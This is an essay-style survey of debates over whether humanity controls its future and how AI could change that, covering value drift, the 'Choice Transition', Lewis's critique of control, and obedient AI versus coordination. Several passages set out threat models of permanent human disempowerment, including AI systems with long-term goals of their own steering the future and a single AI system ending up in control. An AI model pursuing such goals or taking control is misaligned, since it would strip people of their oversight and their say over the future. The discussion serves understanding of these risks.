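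Any of these could come true even if every AI system did what its users intended. An employer's machines could leave workers with no bargaining power. Recommendation systems could keep giving students the videos they chose, on a platform the students would pay to be rid of. Governments could miss their opportunity for purely political reasons, which is how Garfinkel explains the failure of the Baruch Plan for controlling nuclear weapons.

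In *Are We Losing Control?*, Edward Lee answers no, because he thinks people never had control to lose. He thinks software engineers are more like sources of mutation in an evolving population than like designers. He quotes the French philosopher Alain on the fishing boats of Brittany. Builders copied older boats, and badly made boats sank before anyone could copy them, so Alain concluded that the sea had fashioned the boats. Lee still believes that people can nudge technology, for instance by educating its users as well as regulating its makers, and he says gentle nudging can redirect even a supertanker. But a crew that can reliably redirect a supertanker controls it. The comparison supports Lee's conclusion only if nobody can predict where the ship will go after each nudge.

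According to MIT's *AI's biggest secret*, the economist Daron Acemoglu argues that AI's effects on jobs, democracy and geopolitics depend on the choices people make in developing it. His argument can hold even if no one controls those effects, because they can result from the combined choices of many people.

### Would values have changed anyway?

Garfinkel thinks values mostly changed in response to technology. The economist Robin Hanson is more concerned with the values themselves, and expects them to keep changing with or without AI. His *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025) responds to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone. As Hanson paraphrases them, a mind's training is little help in predicting what it will want once it is far more powerful, and most of the things it could want would lead it to kill us. Hanson objects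 that this reasoning would apply to any descendants who differ from us, including human ones, so every generation would have to fear that its successors would kill it.

Hanson had a similar exchange with the AI researcher Katja Grace, which the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrases in *Tales from the Drift Wars*. Grace said it would be bad if most of the long-term future went to value systems that produced nothing she thought good. Hanson replied that human values have always changed, and asked whether she feared faster change or a different kind of change.

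Human biology may limit how far values drift over generations. Suppose each generation drops a random tenth of the values it inherits. About 35 percent of the original values remain after 10 generations, and only half a percent after 50. If biology holds 40 percent of values in place and only the rest can drift, about 61 percent remain after 10 generations and 40 percent after 50, and the share never falls below 40 percent. Garfinkel thinks biology gives people at least a strong bias towards certain values, and that AI systems need not share it. Hanson sees less of a difference, because culture makes people quite pliable too.

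Fifty human generations take more than a thousand years, but AI systems might go through as many rounds of change in a few years. Hanson isn't sure why anyone should care about clock time, as opposed to how much the creatures live through. One reason is that people need clock time to notice a change and respond to it. A legislature that takes five years to pass a law can correct a custom that shifts over a century, but not one that shifts every month. A comment on *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* similarly says that value drift is not specific to AI, but that AI makes it urgent.

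The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines Hanson's view in an essay from his series "Otherness and control in the age of AGI". Hanson accuses people who worry about AI of "othering" it, meaning fearing it because it is different. In Carlsmith's reconstruction of the argument, people fear future AI more than future humans because they think AI is more likely to murder, steal and seize power, and more likely to create a worthless future. Hanson denies both and concludes that the extra fear is just partiality towards one's own group.

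Hanson's denial rests partly on the idea that AI systems will resemble us, because companies will design them to fit human roles and the law will constrain them. Carlsmith thinks this needs more argument, because a system trained to do a human job need not have human values, and laws that protect people may not hold if AI systems have most of the hard power. He takes more seriously the claim that future humans will differ from us more than we expect, and he grants it for the sake of argument. But if our descendants would come to want nothing but paperclips even without AI, Carlsmith says, anyone who cares about the future should want people to exert more control over it, which is the opposite of what Hanson wants.

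Carlsmith thinks it proves little that we are glad the ancient Greeks did not make us more Greek, because almost anyone is glad to have the values they ended up with. Even creatures who wanted to maximise suffering would be glad that nobody had prevented them. He would ask instead whether the Greeks would be glad if they could reflect on it. Aristotle defended slavery, but perhaps a good enough argument would have changed his mind. If so, he would have been mistaken, by his own standards, to stop later people from abolishing it.

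Hanson cannot easily use this answer, because he does not think reason had much to do with how values changed. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, he says values typically change through fights between factions, whose winners then tell everyone why they should be happy about it. If he is right, the Greeks might be horrified by us however long they reflected, and their case would be a poor model for leaving the future alone.

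Carlsmith's logic seems right, but he does not claim it settles how much control to seek. He still feels uncomfortable about controlling the values of future people and thinks others should take that discomfort seriously. He also distinguishes steering the future from fixing it in place. People who want to avoid a future of paperclips can still leave room for moral progress that they would endorse if they understood it.

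### What people could still lose

Some people who accept Garfinkel's history reply that AI could destroy humanity's potential to control its future even if humanity has never used it, just as a person can lose an inheritance she has never spent. A stronger version of this reply is that AI will take control one way or another, so deciding how this happens is humanity's first and last opportunity to control its future. This version is less likely to be true but would matter more if it were. Either way, the size of the loss depends on how likely people were to use their potential. The ozone treaty shows that the chance is not zero, but one treaty about a few gases is weak evidence that humanity could ever direct its whole future.

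People can lose control of their own lives even if no one ever controlled the course of history. Garfinkel's example is the film *The Matrix*, in which machines keep people in pods and feed them a simulated world. Those people may have almost as much influence over the distant future as hunter-gatherers had twenty thousand years ago, but they have far less control over what happens to them. In a real case from the early 1930s, Soviet officials forced millions of peasant families into collective farms. The families had never directed the course of history, but they lost the control they'd had over decisions such as what to sow and when to sell a cow. This reply is hard to dispute, but accepting it means dropping the phrase "humanity's control of its future" and talking about people's control of their lives instead, which was Garfinkel's first suggestion.

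Another reply is that people could often correct unchosen outcomes in the past and might be unable to in future. The writer Joan Westenberg points out that child labour and the 60-hour week were once normal, and that they ended because people organised against them. Other outcomes were harder to reverse. Farming feeds many more people from the same land than foraging does, so once populations had grown, most people could not return to foraging without starving. Slavery lasted for thousands of years before governments abolished it.

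With AI, a bad outcome might become permanent even if people still wanted to undo it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, count people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost both their influence over civilisation's direction and any realistic way to restore it. By this definition, people could be disempowered while living in comfort. Handing decisions to AI would not be enough by itself, since people might still be able to take them back. *Better Futures*, an essay series from the research group Forethought, argues that such lasting effects are likely soon, partly because people will have greater control over the future and partly because there will be less disruption. A dictator today eventually dies, and his successors may have other aims. If AI systems interpreted and enforced his constitution, his aims could remain in force after everyone who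 agreed with them had died.

A final reply is that human needs limited where the blind processes could lead, because people carried them out. The fishing boats that lasted were those that brought their crews home. If the boats had needed no crew, leaky ones would still have sunk, but boats on which no one could survive might have lasted. AI could remove such limits from an economy or a state by removing its need for people. The limits were always loose, since they ruled out customs that killed everyone who followed them but not customs that made most people miserable. Even so, this is probably the best answer to the claim that people have nothing to lose, because it holds even if no one was ever in control.

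### Who acts for humanity?

Chin and colleagues treat humanity as different in kind from a firm or a state. It has no defined centre of authority, no explicit objectives and no control loop that anyone designed. Its goals emerge as billions of people argue with, persuade and imitate one another. Chin and colleagues describe control at this scale as humanity's collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine its future.

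They also say that humanity has largely been "in the driver's seat" throughout history, which is hard to reconcile with humanity having no centre of authority. That claim holds only if the results of culture and markets count as humanity's goals. A stricter test is whether people deliberately set a goal and reached it. Their example of the ozone treaty passes, because governments did both. The United Nations' development goals pass only in part, because governments agreed on them but did not reliably achieve them. So humanity seems to have controlled some things at some times, through institutions that people built for the purpose.

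AI could weaken even this partial control without taking control itself, for example by leading institutions to make the same mistakes. Suppose three ministries independently check a forecast and each misses a serious error 10 percent of the time. All three miss it only once in a thousand cases. If they all rely on one AI model with the same miss rate, they all miss it once in ten. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that by late 2025, three companies supplied 88 percent of the language-model services that businesses bought through programming interfaces.

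AI can also influence which goals people form. In a 2023 experiment with about 5,000 users of the social network X, those who switched to an algorithmically ranked feed became more conservative in their political attitudes. Chin and colleagues report that the shift lasted even after users returned to a chronological feed. A small effect on each person could change what a whole society wants, though an experiment on one network cannot show how large the combined effect is. Chin and colleagues suggest that when AI is involved, humanity should set its goals slowly enough to check whether new ones do any good. They even see some merit in the slowness of international institutions, although it is a disadvantage when a danger develops quickly.

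### How deliberate steering could take over

Douglas, who also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, and Cotton-Barratt ask what it would take for people to control the future in Garfinkel's demanding sense. They describe history as a series of forces, each producing the next without foresight. Physics gave rise to biological evolution, which gave rise to culture. People can look ahead, but so far they do it well only on a small or medium scale. They can plan a building or a vaccination campaign, but have much less success deciding what international politics should look like in fifty years.

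Cotton-Barratt and Douglas use the term "Choice Transition" for a shift in which deliberate steering becomes the dominant force. Whoever was steering would understand new forces, such as an arms race or a new ideology, well enough to decide which of them could grow, but would not have to be all-powerful or settle every detail. A single ruler could do this, but so could a well-informed democracy, or many groups that disagreed about most things but could still stop a race that all of them would regret. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas think that someone will very likely make such a transition sooner or later. It requires a sufficiently powerful agent or coalition that can see far enough ahead, cares about the long term and can coordinate.

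AI could help with foresight by explaining a policy's likely effects and finding plans that people would miss. It could also make the future harder to predict by speeding up change and adding many systems that react to one another. If forecasts could cover twice as much change but the world changed four times as fast, people would see only half as many years ahead.

AI does less to make people care about the long term. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas expect those who already care to put more effort into shaping what later generations want, which might increase their influence over time. But AI could also intensify competition. A company today can survive while pursuing its owners' values, partly because its rivals employ people with consciences and cannot easily expand to take its place. Rivals run by AI might face neither limit, so a company that sacrificed profit for the sake of the next century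 might fail within a decade. AI systems might also have long-term goals of their own, in which case they would be steering the future instead of us.

On coordination, Cotton-Barratt and Douglas suggest that AI inspectors could check a laboratory or weapons site without leaking its secrets. AI agents could also negotiate for people who do not want to reveal their position. Suppose a seller would accept £80 and a buyer would pay £100, but neither will say so and the talks fail. Two AI agents that knew both figures could agree on £90 and then be deleted, along with the information. Both sides would still be tempted to bluff. If the agents split the difference, a seller who tells her agent that she needs £95 gets £97.50. If the buyer also pretends that he can pay only £85, there is no deal.

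AI could also make coordination easier by reducing the number of people who have to agree. If elites no longer need workers, or one company gets far ahead, a small group could steer alone. Meeting the three conditions therefore does not guarantee a good result. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas's list of who might end up steering includes a democratic world republic, an immortal dictator and a single AI system.

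They think the transition would probably be permanent, because a force that can choose its successors can avoid being replaced. Elias Schmied, commenting on the essay, thinks they make this sound too easy. Most of the earlier forces were forms of competition, so those steering would have to control every kind of competition forever, including competition between ideas in their own decision-making. Permanence also depends on whether those steering keep getting better at holding their position, because even a small risk adds up. If they have a 1 percent chance of losing it each century, they are more likely than not to lose it within about 7,000 years. If they halve that risk every century, their total chance of ever losing it is about 2 percent.

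### Would such control be good?

In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), the British writer C. S. Lewis argued that what people call humanity's power over nature is often the power of some people over others. If one age learned to make its descendants whatever it pleased, he wrote, "all men who live after it are the patients of that power". He argued that better machines would not make those descendants stronger, because their ancestors would already have decided how the machines would be used. Lewis compared the old kind of education to grown birds teaching young ones to fly, and the new kind to a poultry-keeper shaping young birds for purposes they know nothing about.

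In a discussion of *The Choice Transition*, one of its authors replies that the transition needs neither a ruling minority nor the power to design future people, and that those steering would only have to manage what happens between people. A treaty against an arms race changes the situation the next generation faces, while a programme to breed obedient children changes who the next generation will be. This distinction is useful, but the two can be hard to keep apart, because people raised in a different situation come to want different things. A government that manages what schools teach and which ideas spread is doing some of both.

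Chin and colleagues cite the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who observes that self-control is usually good while control over other people, as in slavery, is not. When humanity controls its own future, the people alive at the time control both themselves and later generations, who have no say. They can make this less unfair by leaving later generations able to change course. The American constitution binds people who never voted for it, but it includes a procedure for amending it. Forethought similarly proposes commitments that are explicitly temporary.

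Another reason Hayek distrusted large designs is that planners can use only what they know, whereas institutions that grow up gradually draw on what many people have learned, often without being able to explain it. Much of what people value also began as an experiment that no committee would have approved. On this view, a civilisation that allowed only the forces it understood would stop learning. Garfinkel adds that losing the chance to choose is bad only if the generation with that chance would choose something better than what would have happened anyway.

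The case for steering is that forces nobody chose operate regardless of whom they harm. An epidemic, for example, kills people whether or not they deserve to live. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas give the example of factory farming, which arose because many people wanted to eat meat and markets rewarded whoever produced it most cheaply. Many people find the result morally repugnant, and the animals had no part in the market except as goods. A practice can outlast its rivals because it is cheap or aggressive, so its survival is weak evidence that it is good for those who live with it.

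Hayek's argument depends on mistakes being small enough to survive. A society learns from a failed business because other businesses carry on, but nobody would be left to learn from a war that killed everyone. His reasoning therefore gives some support to control that prevents irreversible mistakes and leaves people free to make the rest. Such control would be much more limited than a complete plan for the future, but a body strong enough to prevent every irreversible mistake might itself be impossible to remove.

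### Would obedient AI be enough?

If AI systems did most of a society's work while pursuing aims nobody had given them, a parliament could pass any law and little would change. Collective control of such a society would probably require AI systems that do what people intend. Chin and colleagues add that people might keep control of the things they care about without directly controlling every AI system, much as farmers can grow food without controlling the weather. That seems possible while people have other ways to get what they need, but less so once AI runs the farms, the shops and the courts.

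Obedient AI would not be enough, because obedience leaves open whose orders the systems follow and whether those orders together produce anything people want. Two states with perfectly obedient AI could each tell it to win an arms race, and both would end up poorer and no safer. Greater obedience could even make things worse. In 1991, Soviet troops helped defeat a coup by refusing to storm the Russian parliament, an order that obedient machines would have carried out. Sienicki and Sienicki note that harmful use can begin with a system that works exactly as intended.

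Obedient systems can also leave people less able to decide what to ask for. Chin and colleagues describe three randomised trials in which people solved problems with an AI assistant until the experimenters withdrew it without warning. In a test on fractions, these people then solved 57 percent of the problems, compared with 73 percent for people who never had the assistant. They also gave up more often. This result does not depend on the assistant disobeying anyone. The trials measured short exercises, so they do not show that governments would lose their judgement in the same way. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that something like this could happen to groups as well as individuals. It uses "opting", Edna Ullmann-Margalit's term for choices that transform a life and cannot be undone. AI could make people appear to be making such choices while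 weakening the abilities they need to make them.

Garfinkel concludes that anyone who had assumed that making AI do what its users intend was nearly enough to give humanity control should now expect less from that technical work, and relatively more from work on cooperation. A rough calculation shows that which kind of work helps more depends on the starting chances. Suppose humanity gains control only if AI is obedient and people also coordinate, and put the chances at 90 percent for obedience and, given obedience, 20 percent for coordination. The chance of both is 18 percent. Making obedience certain raises it to 20 percent, while doubling the chance of coordination raises it to 36 percent. If the chance of obedience is only 30 percent, the chance of both starts at 6 percent. Making obedience certain raises it to 20 percent, while doubling the chance of coordination raises it to 12 percent.

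The calculation ignores how the design of AI systems affects coordination. Obedient AI inspectors and negotiators could help rivals reach an agreement and check that everyone kept it. But a government or company with obedient AI soldiers and officials could stop looking for agreement, because it would no longer need anyone else's consent.
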